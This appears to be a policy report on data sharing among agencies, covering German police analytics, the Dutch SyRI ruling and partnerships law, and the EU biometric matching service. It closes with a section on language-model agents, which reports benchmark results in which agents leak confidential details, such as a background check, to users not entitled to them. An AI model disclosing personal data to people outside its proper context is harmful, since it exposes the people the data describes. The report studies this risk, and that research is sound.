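Police have a serious argument that limits on data analysis can hide connections. In its counter-terrorism bill, the government describes automated analysis as central to handling the growing volume of data in investigations (Bundestag). The German broadcaster DW reports that police used VeRA after the attack on the Israeli consulate in Munich in September 2024, and also reports a police union leader's defence of the software. Just after a shooting, officers may need to know within minutes whom the attacker has been in contact with.

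The 2023 ruling allows police to analyze data this way when there is a danger to life. It restricts them most when they want to search widely for crimes that nobody has specific reason to expect. It also limits how they can investigate ordinary crime. If a gang burgles garages in four districts without threatening anyone's life, police couldn't use a platform with almost unlimited data and methods to link the thefts. They might still be allowed a simpler tool that compares burglary files, if legislators wrote a narrower law for it.

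It is hard to judge how many cases the wider tool solves. Hesse has published no independent evaluation, according to Kurz and colleagues. In Bavaria, the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology inspected one version of the software at a cost of €430,000 but didn't assess how often it produces false matches. States could start by recording, for each successful case, whether separate searches of the old databases would have found the same link in time.

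### Do the limits work in practice?

The ruling doesn't seem to have made the platform a rare emergency measure in Hesse, where police clearly treat it as an everyday tool. Journalists found that they now use it about 15,000 times a year, or 60 times every working day. The state had reported 14,000 cases a year to the court, though the two figures may not count the same thing. Bavaria has roughly twice as many people, but its police initially used their system, VeRA, at a rate of about 140 times a year. VeRA was new, which may explain part of the gap.

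Access rights limit what officers see more than what the software processes. After the 2023 ruling, according to press research that Kurz and colleagues cite, Hesse hid some results from its roughly 2,000 users but kept feeding the same data into the system. Hiding results protects people from a curious officer, but it doesn't stop the software from combining their records, which also concerned the court.

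The audit log has a similar gap. Hesse's law requires police to record who used the platform, but not how the software processed the data. An inspector might learn that an officer ran a search, but not which witnesses' records the software linked. Palantir's staff also install updates that can change how the software weighs and connects information. Kurz and colleagues therefore want the log to show which personal data went into each analysis, and police to document which version of the software was running. Otherwise a defendant might not be able to reconstruct how he became a suspect.

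It is also unclear who is responsible for faults. Pfeffer (2026) writes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that these tools usually count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which places duties on the provider of such a system. Kurz and colleagues think Hesse's police are the provider because they run a modified version of Gotham, but the police depend on Palantir to correct errors. If an update makes the results less accurate, it isn't settled whether the police or Palantir is responsible.

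Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026), in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates*, argue that efficient software can remove bureaucratic delays that act as a check on the police. When an officer has to request a file from another office, someone there can ask why she needs it. A shared platform removes that check unless legislators require an equivalent, such as approval from someone outside the investigation before officers search another agency's records.

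Legislators could also put less data into the platform. Bergemann and Kinz (2026) note in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts* that the court explained in detail how to reduce the intrusion, particularly by choosing which databases to include, and that lawmakers have made little use of this advice. Botta (2026) goes further in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, arguing that permanently merging police databases is a serious intrusion before anyone runs a search, and that the lack of storage limits is enough to make a law unconstitutional.

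Leaving out the case management system would protect most witnesses and accident victims without relying on labels, access rights or logs. But Hesse included it because it holds reports too recent to appear in any other police database, which may be the ones police need most during an attack. Legislators could keep it out of routine searches and let police add it, with a written reason, when there is a specific danger to life.

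## The Netherlands: the SyRI ruling and the law on agency partnerships

Most of the German disputes concern records that the police already hold. In the Netherlands, partnerships that go back at least to 2003 also pool records from city halls, tax inspectors, benefits offices and immigration officials. In 2020 a court struck down the rules for SyRI, a fraud detection system that such partnerships could use. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law that lets four partnerships share data, all of which include the police.

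### From water bills to risk scores

In 2003, Dutch agencies signed an agreement to use joint teams against benefit fraud, tax fraud and illegal work. A 2005 project called Waterproof matched the living situations declared by welfare recipients in 65 municipalities against their water consumption, presumably because very low use suggests that nobody lives at an address. After the data protection authority criticised the project, investigators moved the matching into a closed environment known as the "black box". This history comes from the Hague District Court's judgment on SyRI, *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020).

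SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) got its own legal basis in 2014. The joint teams ran 160 projects between 2008 and 2014 and used SyRI or its precursors in 22 of them. Agencies launched five more SyRI projects from 2015, including two in Rotterdam and one each in Capelle aan den IJssel and Haarlem. The government confirmed in court that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts".

### How a household got onto the list

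A project began when two or more agencies, such as a city and the tax administration, asked the minister of social affairs to run SyRI. They had to state their goal, the data they would supply and the risk model they wanted. Each agency certified that its own data were necessary. A national steering group of interested agencies advised the minister, who announced the project in the government gazette.

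The agencies then sent their files to a foundation that handles data exchange for municipal benefits offices. It merged the files, replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, and ran the coded records through the risk model. It decoded only the records the model flagged and passed them to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who picked the cases worth investigating. The agencies received a risk report on each case, which the ministry could keep for two years. Police and prosecutors could request the reports but couldn't supply data.

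The model gave points for each warning sign and flagged anyone whose total reached a cut-off. One sign might be that someone received welfare as a single person but a healthcare allowance as part of a couple. The government told the court that signs less likely to occur could add more points.

But a rare sign isn't necessarily evidence of fraud. Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 of a district's 10,000 households commit fraud. If a sign appears in 1% of honest and dishonest households alike, it picks out 100 households, of which three are dishonest, which is no better than choosing at random. If another sign appears in 10% of the dishonest households and 1% of the honest ones, it picks out 127, of which 30 are dishonest, or about 24%. The two signs are almost equally rare, so an outsider would need to see the indicators and the evidence behind them to tell which is useful. The government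 kept both secret so that people couldn't change their behaviour to avoid detection.

It is also unclear how much fraud SyRI found. The claimants argued that the projects had produced nothing useful. The court found that the system met a real need, but it relied on estimates of fraud in general, such as €153 million in social security, and not on SyRI's results. It held that the government didn't have to prove beforehand that the system worked. Agencies had to tell the minister the outcome of each risk report, so the ministry should have had the figures to settle the argument.

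### The ruling of February 5, 2020

Several civil society groups had sued, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, warned the court of threats to human rights, "in particular for the poorest in society", according to the American Society of International Law.

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a government interfere with private life only under a law, for a legitimate aim, and no more than a democratic society needs. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate and pressing aim, but it found that the SyRI rules violated Article 8 because they didn't strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy.

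Secrecy was the main reason the court ruled against SyRI. The government assured the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree and was not self-learning, but the judges couldn't check this without seeing the model. A household couldn't contest a risk report either, because officials didn't have to tell anyone that a report existed. The judges also took seriously the risk that the model was picking people by income or migration background, which nobody could rule out. Having analysts check the model's results didn't solve the problem, because their method was secret too.

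The judges also objected that nobody independent had reviewed the combined data. The rules allowed 17 broad categories, and the court found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that they left out. Each agency judged only its own files. A city might reasonably see little harm in supplying addresses, and a tax office in supplying debt records, even though the merged file describes most of a household's life. The steering group couldn't serve as an independent check, since its advice didn't bind the minister and its members had an interest in catching fraud. Germany's Constitutional Court later similarly treated linking records as a separate intrusion.

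The court found the purposes of the data sharing specific enough and didn't object to risk profiles as such. The agencies kept their general power to exchange data in partnerships that didn't use SyRI. The judges declined to order the government to publish the model or destroy the data. A legislator could therefore read the judgment as a list of defects to fix.

### Four partnerships under one law

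The government sent parliament its bill on data processing by partnerships less than three months after the ruling, though it had drafted the first version earlier. The law took effect on March 1, 2025 (Government of the Netherlands, *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act*, 2024). Its text is in the official law gazette (Staatsblad, *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden*, 2024).

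The law covers four kinds of existing partnership. The Financial Expertise Centre deals with threats to the financial system, and a unit called iCOV traces criminal or unexplained wealth. Regional Information and Expertise Centres fight organised crime. Care and Safety Houses discuss people whose problems combine crime, serious nuisance or danger with a need for care.

Before the law, these partnerships relied on their own agreements, and members often had to find a separate legal ground for each exchange. The law names 12 kinds of member for a regional centre, which makes 66 possible pairs. Members now have a general duty to supply the listed data to the partnership when its purpose requires it, but they can refuse for weighty reasons.

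### A bar permit in a regional centre

Suppose a woman asks her mayor for a permit to open a bar, and the police have a tip that a drug dealer is investing in local bars. Mayors belong to the regional centres partly because of their licensing powers. The centre's members must first decide whether the tip concerns organised crime and is serious enough, considering the kind of tip and how many members have reported something similar.

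If it is, they can pool her housing, vehicle, financial and business records, and her earlier permit applications and the decisions on them. Where necessary, they can add tax, police and criminal justice records, and for a case meeting they can also use some of the more protected police files. They can do the same for people close to her, so her brother's tax affairs may come up at the meeting. The members then agree who should act. The tax office might audit her, the police might open an investigation, or the mayor might refuse the permit.

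Membership doesn't change anyone's powers, so the mayor still has to decide under licensing law. But he may now know things that his licensing staff had no power to find out. The government has defended this as normal. Germany's test for reusing intrusive surveillance data is stricter. A tip that justifies a police inquiry may also be too weak to justify refusing a permit.

### The safeguards

Several safeguards in the law address the faults that the court found in SyRI. A partnership that uses automated analysis must explain its patterns and indicators to the public. The bill let members withhold this explanation for weighty reasons, but the lower house removed the exception. The law bans algorithms whose results people can't trace and check, and a person must review how a result came about before the partnership passes it on. If the analysis reveals an error in a record, the partnership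 must correct it and alert the agency that supplied the record. The London homelessness partners had left that step unsettled. The Dutch rules apply only to forms of analysis that the government designates by decree, so they don't cover officials comparing files in a meeting.

Each partnership must also have a committee that advises on lawfulness. It reviews new and changed uses of personal data and proposes ways to fix unlawful ones, so one body looks at the combined data, which no independent body did for SyRI. The committee must check that sharing results with an outsider is lawful before they are shared. Apart from this check, its advice isn't binding. The partnership's members set up the committee, and the law leaves its composition to a decree without requiring independent members. A committee made up of the members' own lawyers would have much the same weakness as SyRI's steering group.

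Partnerships must log their use of personal data and normally delete the data within five years. They must commission regular privacy audits, send the results to the data protection authority and repeat the audit within a year for any part that fails.

It is hard to tell how well this works, because the law makes little of it public. Before the law took effect, VRNHN (2025), a regional safety authority in North Holland, told staff in a factsheet that it would end the uncertainty over what they could share. The annual reports may show whether that was right, since they must describe how useful members found the results, though they can leave out details that would endanger the work. The law doesn't require anyone to publish the audits. The annual reports also don't have to state how often people complained or how often members ignored the committee. If partnerships published those two counts,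 outsiders could start to judge whether the committees restrain anyone.

### The objections and the replies

In its advice on the first version of the bill, the Council of State agreed that the partnerships needed a law (Raad van State, 2020). But that version would have let the government choose the partnerships and their purposes by decree, and the Council found it too vague to satisfy the constitution. The Council also objected that making all members jointly responsible left it unclear who was responsible. The government then wrote the four partnerships, their members and their data into the bill.

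Two years later the Council was much more positive. In a second opinion (Raad van State, 2021), it called the amended bill an important improvement on sharing data without a legal basis, and argued that the rule of law requires effective crime-fighting as well as privacy. It still wanted better reasons for including the Care and Safety Houses. The justice minister replied that the Houses keep vulnerable people from turning to crime.

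The data protection authority remained opposed. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) advised the Senate to reject the bill because it had no clear threshold of suspicion, so officials could secretly examine almost anyone. People also couldn't find out which of their data the agencies had exchanged or where it had gone. The authority's chair said the bill went further than SyRI, according to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine.

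The authority suggested a clear, objective trigger, similar to the rules under which banks report unusual transactions. The government answered that a warning about someone had to come out of the analysis, not start it. A strict trigger would miss cases where several agencies each hold a harmless-looking fact that matters only in combination, but without one, anybody's records can go into the analysis. The regional centres do need a tip first, but the members who want to use the data judge whether the tip is good enough.

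In the Senate record *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (Eerste Kamer, 2021), the minister also argued that the partnerships can only combine data their members already lawfully hold. This is a weak defence, because SyRI used existing files too. His other concessions mattered more. He promised a decree that would define the starting point more closely and tie iCOV's secondary tasks, such as collecting government debts, to its main work on criminal wealth. He also agreed that the government should create new partnerships by decree only in emergencies, and parliament amended the law on that point in June 2024.

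The government told the Senate (Eerste Kamer) that it had responded to the authority's 2023 request for further changes by adopting three mostly technical comments on the decree and leaving the bill unchanged. In *Behandeling voorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking door Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), the coalition that had won the SyRI case urged senators to vote no. An MP for the party NSC told the lower house (Tweede Kamer) that the law risked repeating the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. The Senate passed the bill after the minister reassured doubters that agencies would normally notify people about the sharing of their data, Computable reported.

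### Whom to complain to

SyRI had one controller, the minister, but having a single place to go helped people very little because they didn't know they were on a list. Under the new law, the members of a partnership are joint controllers, and one public agency in each partnership must serve as the contact point for people who want to see or correct their data. One of the members' data protection officers also coordinates for the partnership. A single contact point is clearer than a choice among 12 agencies, though people can still approach any of them.

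The woman with the bar would know where to write if somebody told her about the meeting. The law is less helpful if she wants a mistake corrected. She would have to challenge the refusal with the mayor, ask the contact point for her data and perhaps get the police to correct their file. Each office could truthfully tell her that another one had to act, which is the problem of many hands again. In the Care and Safety Houses, private members such as mental health clinics aren't joint controllers.

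Joint responsibility therefore makes it clearer where to send a complaint, but not who has to fix the problem. The Council of State's original criticism still largely holds. It would help if refusal letters named the partnership, its contact point and the agency whose records counted against the applicant, unless that would expose an investigation. It would also help if the contact point had to pursue a correction with that agency and tell the applicant, by a fixed date, what had changed.

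## The European Union's shared biometric matching service

The Dutch law on partnerships doesn't settle who has to correct a mistake, but EU law is clearer about the EU's own border and police databases. It names the authority that must decide whether two records belong to the same person, and it sets deadlines for corrections. These rules matter more now that one piece of software compares fingerprints and faces for several databases, each with its own legal purpose.

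The shared biometric matching service is software that turns fingerprints and photographs of faces into templates and keeps them in a central store. eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the large databases on borders, asylum and policing, put it into operation in May 2025. Two EU regulations from 2019 set its rules. One covers borders and visas, and the other, *Regulation (EU) 2019/818* (2019), covers asylum, policing and criminal records.

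### Six databases and one store of templates

| Database | People it covers | Link to the matching service |
|---|---|---|
| Visa Information System | Applicants for short-stay visas | May 2025 |
| Entry/Exit System | Short-stay visitors from outside the EU | October 2025 |
| Eurodac | Asylum seekers and irregular migrants | June 2026 |
| Schengen Information System | Wanted and missing people, and foreigners who must leave | Planned; no link by the end of 2025 |
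| ECRIS-TCN | Non-EU citizens with a conviction in an EU country | Planned |
| ETIAS | Visa-free visitors who need permission to travel | None, because it holds no fingerprints or faces |

The Entry/Exit System, which replaces passport stamps, started in stages on October 12, 2025 and was fully deployed on April 10, 2026. eu-LISA planned to launch ETIAS and ECRIS-TCN after the new Eurodac, according to the 2026 outlook on its *Interoperability* page. A larger visa database is due in 2027 or 2028. From mid-2027, European police forces are due to search one another's face databases through a new router connected to the matching service.

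When the service started, Biometric Update's *EU launches interoperable biometric matching service for border control* reported that it stored 400 million templates. That is more likely the planned size, because only the visa database was connected then. At the end of 2025, the visa database held about 96 million sets of fingerprints and facial images, according to eu-LISA's *2025 Year in Review* (2025).

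The law requires eu-LISA to keep the templates "logically separated" by database. Software rules keep them apart within one central store. Each template includes a reference to the database and record it came from, and the service deletes it automatically when that database deletes the fingerprint or photo.

### A border guard's search

Suppose an Indian engineer living in Britain visits Paris on a visa. She later marries, takes her husband's surname and becomes a British citizen. Two years after the first trip, when all the parts of the system are running, she lands in Lisbon with a British passport and needs no visa.

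A border guard scans a traveller's passport, which sends a query through the European Search Portal, a single search window for all the databases. The portal first checks the guard's user profile, which lists the details he may search with, the databases he may query and the data he may get back. It then queries the Entry/Exit System, the visa and travel permission databases, and the list of wanted people. The guard learns that the traveller has permission to travel, is not on the wanted list and has no entry file under this passport. The asylum and criminal records databases return nothing to him. He needs no approval for these checks because they are part of his job.

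He then takes her fingerprints and photograph to open a file, and opening it starts another search. A component called the multiple-identity detector uses the matching service to compare her new templates with those from the other databases. It finds the old visa file, which has the same fingerprints under a different name and passport number, and connects the two files with a yellow link.

A yellow link between two files means that a person has to decide how they are related. The guard must do this in the traveller's presence and let her explain, within 12 hours if possible. For this task only, he can see the identity data in both files. She shows her marriage certificate, and he changes the link to white, which means that the files belong to one person and there is a lawful explanation. Green would mean two different people with similar details, and red would mean that someone was using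 an identity or passport unlawfully.

Women would run into this more often than men because they change their surnames more often. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) predicted this before the law passed, in *Interoperability and fundamental rights implications* (2018), and expected similar trouble for people with very common names, such as Lee or Mohammed. How often it happens depends on the rule the European Commission writes for which names the software treats as similar.

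If the guard wrongly chose red, other authorities could see the incorrect link. Any authority with access to even one of the linked databases can see a red link and open the connected identity data to fight identity fraud. The law forbids authorities from acting against someone because of a red link alone, so they have to check the records behind it.

The detector was still under construction in June 2026, so its error rate at real borders is unknown.

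### A police officer's search

In countries that have passed a law allowing it, a police officer who stops someone without papers can take their fingerprints on the spot and search the common identity repository. The repository holds one file for each person registered in any of the databases except the wanted list. Each file contains names, dates of birth, nationalities, passport details and, where available, fingerprints and photos.

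She may search only to find out who he is, and only if he has no credible document, refuses to cooperate, or gives her reason to doubt his details or his papers. She may not search for a child under 12 unless it is in the child's best interests. If the search finds him in the repository, she sees his identity data but not which database they came from. She can't see his travel history or visa application. EU law doesn't require a judge or a supervisor to approve the search.

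Before a detective investigating a terrorist attack can search the repository with a fingerprint from the scene, his country must have designated his authority for such work, and he must have reasonable grounds to believe that the databases will help in the specific case. The search returns only the names of the databases that hold a match.

An officer who wants to read the records has to apply for full access under each database's own rules, normally through an office that checks such requests. After a match, the law requires the officer to request full access to at least one database or record why they didn't. This requirement discourages officers from searching only to learn which databases a person appears in.

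A match in Eurodac alone would suggest that the person had applied for asylum or crossed a border irregularly. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, therefore advised in its *Summary of the Opinion of the European Data Protection Supervisor* (2018) that someone check the conditions for access before officers learned even whether a match existed. Legislators didn't follow this advice and settled for having data protection authorities review the search records at least every six months.

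### How accurate the matching has to be

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) sets accuracy limits for the Entry/Exit System. When a guard compares a traveller with her own file, the software must run at a setting that accepts five impostors in 10,000. At that setting, it must wrongly reject fewer than 0.5% of genuine travellers by fingerprint and fewer than 1% by face.

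When the software searches the whole database, it is allowed to return the wrong person in up to one search in 1,000. At that error rate, it must miss fewer than 1.5% of registered people when searching by fingerprint, and fewer than 1% when searching by fingerprint and face together. If 100,000 people visit for the first time on a busy day, about 100 of them could match a stranger.

As with searches of licence photos, wrong matches become more common as the store covers more people. Suppose the software just meets the limit with 100 million people in the store. If the store grew to 400 million with the same threshold, about four searches in 1,000 would return a wrong person, and the 100 wrongly matched visitors would become 400. eu-LISA could make the threshold stricter, but the software would then miss more registered people. Connecting a new database can therefore make searches of the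 whole store less accurate for everyone who relies on them. This estimate treats every comparison as equally likely to produce a wrong match, but in practice a smudged print matches strangers more often than a clear one.

eu-LISA must measure the errors at least once a month. It takes a traveller whose identity a guard has just confirmed, leaves her templates out of the store and searches for her. Any result is then a false match. It also searches with her templates included, and if the software doesn't find her, that counts as a miss. This is a good test, because it uses the prints and photos that guards really collect, and staff don't need to see anyone's data.

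eu-LISA reports how often the databases in operation were available in 2025 but doesn't report error rates. A March 2026 policy brief listed on eu-LISA's *Biometrics* page describes independent evaluation of biometric technology in the EU as "fragmented and inconsistent" and calls for an independent body to do it.

An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for some groups. If the software wrongly rejected 5% of a group that makes up a tenth of travellers, and 0.5% of everyone else, the overall rate would be 0.95%, which is within the limit for faces. FRA warned that poor lighting makes face matching less reliable for people with very dark skin, and that fingerprints become less reliable as children grow and as fingertips wear with age. eu-LISA could publish separate error rates for age groups, and countries could test cameras on people with different skin tones before installing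 them.

### One fault for every user

Suppose an update makes the software worse at reading worn fingertips. A border guard could then turn away a lawful visitor whose prints no longer match, while a visa officer misses an earlier application under another name and an asylum office fails to notice that an applicant has already applied elsewhere. Once the wanted list is connected, a fugitive might also get through. If each database had its own matching software, the update would affect only one of them.

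If the search portal breaks down, officers can search the databases directly. They couldn't match fingerprints that way, because the matching service replaces the databases' own central systems for that job. They would have to rely on names and passports, or on countries' own copies of the wanted list, which can use national fingerprint software.

The databases sometimes fail. The Entry/Exit System was available 97.13% of the time in 2025, compared with 99.92% for the Schengen Information System. If eu-LISA measured this around the clock from the launch to the end of the year, the Entry/Exit System was down for about 56 hours. The availability figure doesn't show whether the matching service caused the downtime. When the new Eurodac started in June 2026, a glitch during a scheduled update disrupted service in several countries, according to Biometric Update's *EU rolls out new Eurodac system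 with facial biometrics, interoperability*.

A single matching service also has advantages, because eu-LISA can fix a fault once for everybody and hold all the databases to one minimum standard for print and photo quality. But a security breach would be worse. The EDPS warned that a leak from the common identity repository could seriously harm a very large number of people, and nobody can replace a stolen fingerprint the way they would a password.

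### Who answers for what

The national authorities that enter a person's data, such as border police and visa offices, are the controllers of that data and of the template the service makes from it. eu-LISA is a processor. It builds and operates the system, but may read the personal data only to produce anonymous statistics. The European Commission writes the detailed rules, including the performance requirements for the matching service.

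National data protection authorities supervise their own country's users, while the EDPS audits eu-LISA and Europol, the EU's police agency. The EDPS also comments on new technical rules, such as those on the use of facial images in ECRIS-TCN (EDPS, 2025).

If the engineer in Lisbon got a red link by mistake, the Portuguese authorities would normally have to tell her in writing, though they could withhold the letter to protect security or an investigation. She could complain to any member state. If that state wasn't responsible for the link, it would have seven days to contact Portugal, which would then have 30 days to check the data. She should get an answer within 45 days, or 60 in a complicated case. If the authorities refused her request, they would have to give written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. The Dutch bar owner had no such timetable. This procedure covers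 only links made by the detector, and a mistake in a visa file falls under the visa database's own rules.

She could claim compensation from Portugal for an unlawful decision by its guard. Her claim would be harder if a badly chosen threshold had caused the problem. Portugal could avoid paying by proving that it wasn't responsible, and she would then need to show that eu-LISA had broken the rules. If eu-LISA had kept to performance limits that the Commission set too loosely, she might have no claim against either Portugal or eu-LISA.

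The audit rules also leave a gap, because eu-LISA and the member states must log searches but normally delete the logs after a year, while full audits are required only every four years. An audit in the fourth year would have no logs from the first three unless an inquiry had already begun. The six-monthly reviews partly solve this for searches about serious crime, but the law doesn't require them for police identity checks, where an officer needs less reason to search. Keeping the identity check logs until the next audit would be a simple improvement.

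### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, puts the strictest duties on AI it classes as high-risk, including many systems used in biometrics, policing and border control. Providers must manage risks, test accuracy, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Public bodies generally have to assess the effects on people's rights before using these systems. eu-LISA has said the matching service uses AI to make matching faster and more accurate, so identifying people at the border is the kind of use these duties are meant for.

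In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems in fields such as biometrics and migration from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until someone substantially modifies them, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

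As adopted in 2024, the Act gives AI components of the large EU databases a separate deadline of December 31, 2030, if they were in service before August 2, 2027. On that timetable, the matching service could run for more than five years before it had to comply. Replacing software that so many countries depend on takes time, but the service was still being designed when the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, so its builders could have prepared for the new duties.

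The Act wouldn't necessarily make the error rates public either. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for users, so a national border force would get the figures, but a traveller might not.

### Do the purposes stay separate?

The Commission's proposal started from the principle that connecting the databases wouldn't let officers see more than before. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found several exceptions and thought the proposals partly blurred the line between managing migration and fighting crime. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) called connecting the databases a "point of no return". Three of the six databases didn't exist yet, which made the effects almost impossible to assess.

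Legislators took much of this advice. They kept DNA and palm prints out of the matching service, as FRA had recommended. They also stated explicitly that the portal may not reveal data a user has no right to see. The police may search during an identity check only in listed circumstances and only if they begin the procedure in the person's presence, much as the EDPS had proposed.

The separation mostly works for the border guard, because his profile limits him to the databases he needs. It is weaker for the police officer. Every database except the wanted list had restricted police access to cases of terrorism and serious crime, but she can search their identity data after stopping a man for a minor offence. The EU made this lawful partly by widening the databases' legal purposes, though each database still has its own. The 2019 law gave the Entry/Exit System a new objective, to "ensure the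 correct identification of persons", and amended the visa law in a similar way.

Under the German test, the state must be able to lawfully collect the data afresh for the new purpose. The test applies only to intrusive surveillance, but it is useful here too. A government would struggle to justify fingerprinting every tourist in case the police later stopped one without a passport.

The EDPS also argued that the police should be able to search foreigners' data to keep public order only if they can search a similar register of their own country's citizens on the same terms. Otherwise, the law seems to presume that foreigners are a security threat. Legislators only told countries to consider the need to avoid discrimination.

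There is a reasonable case for the identity checks. A visitor who has lost her passport might spend hours in a police station, when a fingerprint could clear her in minutes. FRA also pointed out that connected databases could help find unaccompanied children who go missing from reception centres, because police could link a child to both an asylum record and a missing-person entry. But a country could allow identity checks for people who can't prove who they are and still refuse to use them for general public order.

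Further uses are likely. In 2018 FRA foresaw that the police exchange of biometric data might later join the system, and the router due in 2027 will connect the two. FRA also thought authorities might want to compare faces from surveillance cameras with the stored photos. The 2019 law doesn't allow that for ordinary identity checks, because the officer must take the biometric data from a person who is present.

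National police and Europol sent only about 1,100 of the 1.1 million sets of fingerprints submitted to Eurodac in 2025, when the rules still required them to search other databases first. If eu-LISA publishes the same count for the new Eurodac, along with the number of identity checks in each country, outsiders will be able to see whether police access stays exceptional.

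## Can one language model keep agencies' data apart?

The EU's search portal can limit what each user sees because each database stores facts in fixed fields, and the portal returns only the fields that the user's profile allows. A language model, a program that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and writes new text from them, has no such fields. Suppose the four agencies in the imagined city replaced their search screens with one AI agent, a language model that can search records and take steps toward a goal. A detective, a judge, a licensing clerk and a traffic planner would type questions in plain language, and the agent would choose which records to look up and what to write back. Even if the city kept its four databases separate, the agent could pass facts from one agency to another.

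When researchers let a model decide what to share, even strong models from 2026 do poorly. Ordinary software that controls what the model may read works much better, but some data still leaks.

### How data can cross

Training adjusts a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it writes. The model can memorise personal details and later expose them, which *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes as the traditional concern of research on model privacy. If the city trained the shared model on police reports, the licensing office would be using a model containing traces of those reports. Deleting a report from the police database wouldn't remove its traces from the model, and retraining to remove them is often expensive.

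Stored memory is a more ordinary risk. Many agents save notes from past conversations so that users don't have to repeat themselves. A detective might tell the agent that she suspects a taxi firm of carrying drugs. When a clerk later asks about the firm's licence, the agent may bring up the detective's suspicion because it is relevant.

Document search has a similar weakness. An agent typically finds documents that match a question and writes its answer from them. If it uses a master login for all four databases, it will fetch whatever is relevant, including files that the person asking isn't allowed to see. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) calls this over-retrieval. It also points out that software can leak information just by ranking documents before it checks permissions, because a confidential file can change the order of the results.

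A model can also work out a fact that no agency disclosed. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) separates inference, where one answer is enough to deduce a hidden fact, from composition, where deducing it takes several answers. It calls composition the problem that step-by-step controls address least.

### Contextual integrity

To count leaks, researchers need a definition of improper disclosure. Most use the theory of contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004. She argued that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which people expect to share with a physician. Sharing the same data with a bank's loan officer would violate their expectations.

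Contextual integrity describes each flow of information by five things: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence or under a court order. The transport department might properly send a plate reading to a detective under a court order, but sending the same reading to a licensing clerk, or without an order, may be improper. Contextual integrity is therefore a more detailed test than purpose limitation.

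Thornton and colleagues stress, however, that the theory can be used to compare a flow of information with an established norm, but not to decide what the norm should be. America's health privacy law, for example, may limit who can see a clinical record without settling which nurse in a clinic should see a particular patient's record. When San Diego's police and council disagreed about tracking an officer with plate readers, they were disputing the norm itself, so testing a model could not have settled the matter.

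### What the experiments found

ConfAIde, an early benchmark from 2023, gave models information in conversation and found that they often revealed information that the context required them to keep private. PrivacyLens followed in 2024 and tested models' actions as well as their statements by having them use software tools.

Recent tests give agents whole sets of applications to work in. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 936 office tasks across 11 applications, including email, calendars and shared documents, all involving invented people. In one task, someone in human resources asks for an update on a job candidate to send to the hiring manager. An agent running the model GPT-6 Astra found a confidential background check while reading the files and included it in the update. The researchers hadn't told the agents which details were off limits, but they based the limits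 on laws such as the GDPR and the US Privacy Act.

The 12 agents completed between 94% and 99% of the tasks. In a single run, Claude Opus 5 in the program Claude Code leaked protected details least often, in 32.5% of tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software leaked them most often, in 94.4%. The program also affected the leak rate, since Claude Opus 5 leaked details in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in a different program.

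These rates are much higher than a city should expect in ordinary use, because the researchers worded the requests to tempt agents into oversharing and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once in five runs on 46% of tasks. If its leaks had been spread randomly across tasks, that figure would have been 86% (1 − 0.675⁵), so the leaks were concentrated in certain tasks. A city could therefore find many of the requests that cause leaks by testing its agent several times on realistic ones before launch.

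On average, the agents leaked 17.1% of the credit card details they should have protected, but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences. Card numbers are secret almost everywhere, but most of what agencies hold is more like the booking details, which are secret only from certain people.

### One system, many users

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) presents the benchmark closest to the imagined city. In each of its 265 invented scenarios, some of them in public administration, a team shares one system. The researchers labelled every fact for whether the task required it and which users could properly know it. This let them distinguish a model that used an irrelevant secret from one that passed a useful fact to the wrong colleague. Outside reviewers checked the labels only for the IT tasks. They agreed with 86.5% of the labels on relevance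 and 80.6% of those on who could know a fact, so some of the counted leaks are debatable.

All eight models had strong instructions to protect privacy. When one agent held everybody's information, they picked up an average of 36.8% of the facts they should have left out, counting any fact that appeared in at least one of three runs. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks, 83.3%, but picked up 40.3% of those facts. GPT-6 Astra solved 76.3% of the tasks and picked up 19.3% of those facts.

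The researchers then gave each user a separate agent that held only that user's information and had to ask the other agents for anything else. The average fell to 19.0%. Claude Fable 5.1 balanced privacy and usefulness well, picking up only 11.4% of the improper facts while solving 71.1% of the tasks, but GPT-6 Astra solved only 41.9%. Across all the designs and models, at least 79.6% of runs either leaked something or missed a fact that the task required. *Got a Secret?* (2026) also reports that agents became more likely to disclose their own secrets after seeing others do so, which means one agency's careless agent could make the others more likely to leak.

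Gupta and colleagues also looked at which facts leaked. In the single-agent design, GPT-5.6 Sol used 0.2% of the personal details unrelated to the task, 35.7% of the private details attached to a useful fact, such as the medical reason for an absence, and 42.9% of the facts that looked relevant but shouldn't have affected the decision. This is a problem for agencies because the facts a model is worst at leaving out include those like a detective's suspicion about a taxi driver, which looks very relevant to his licence.

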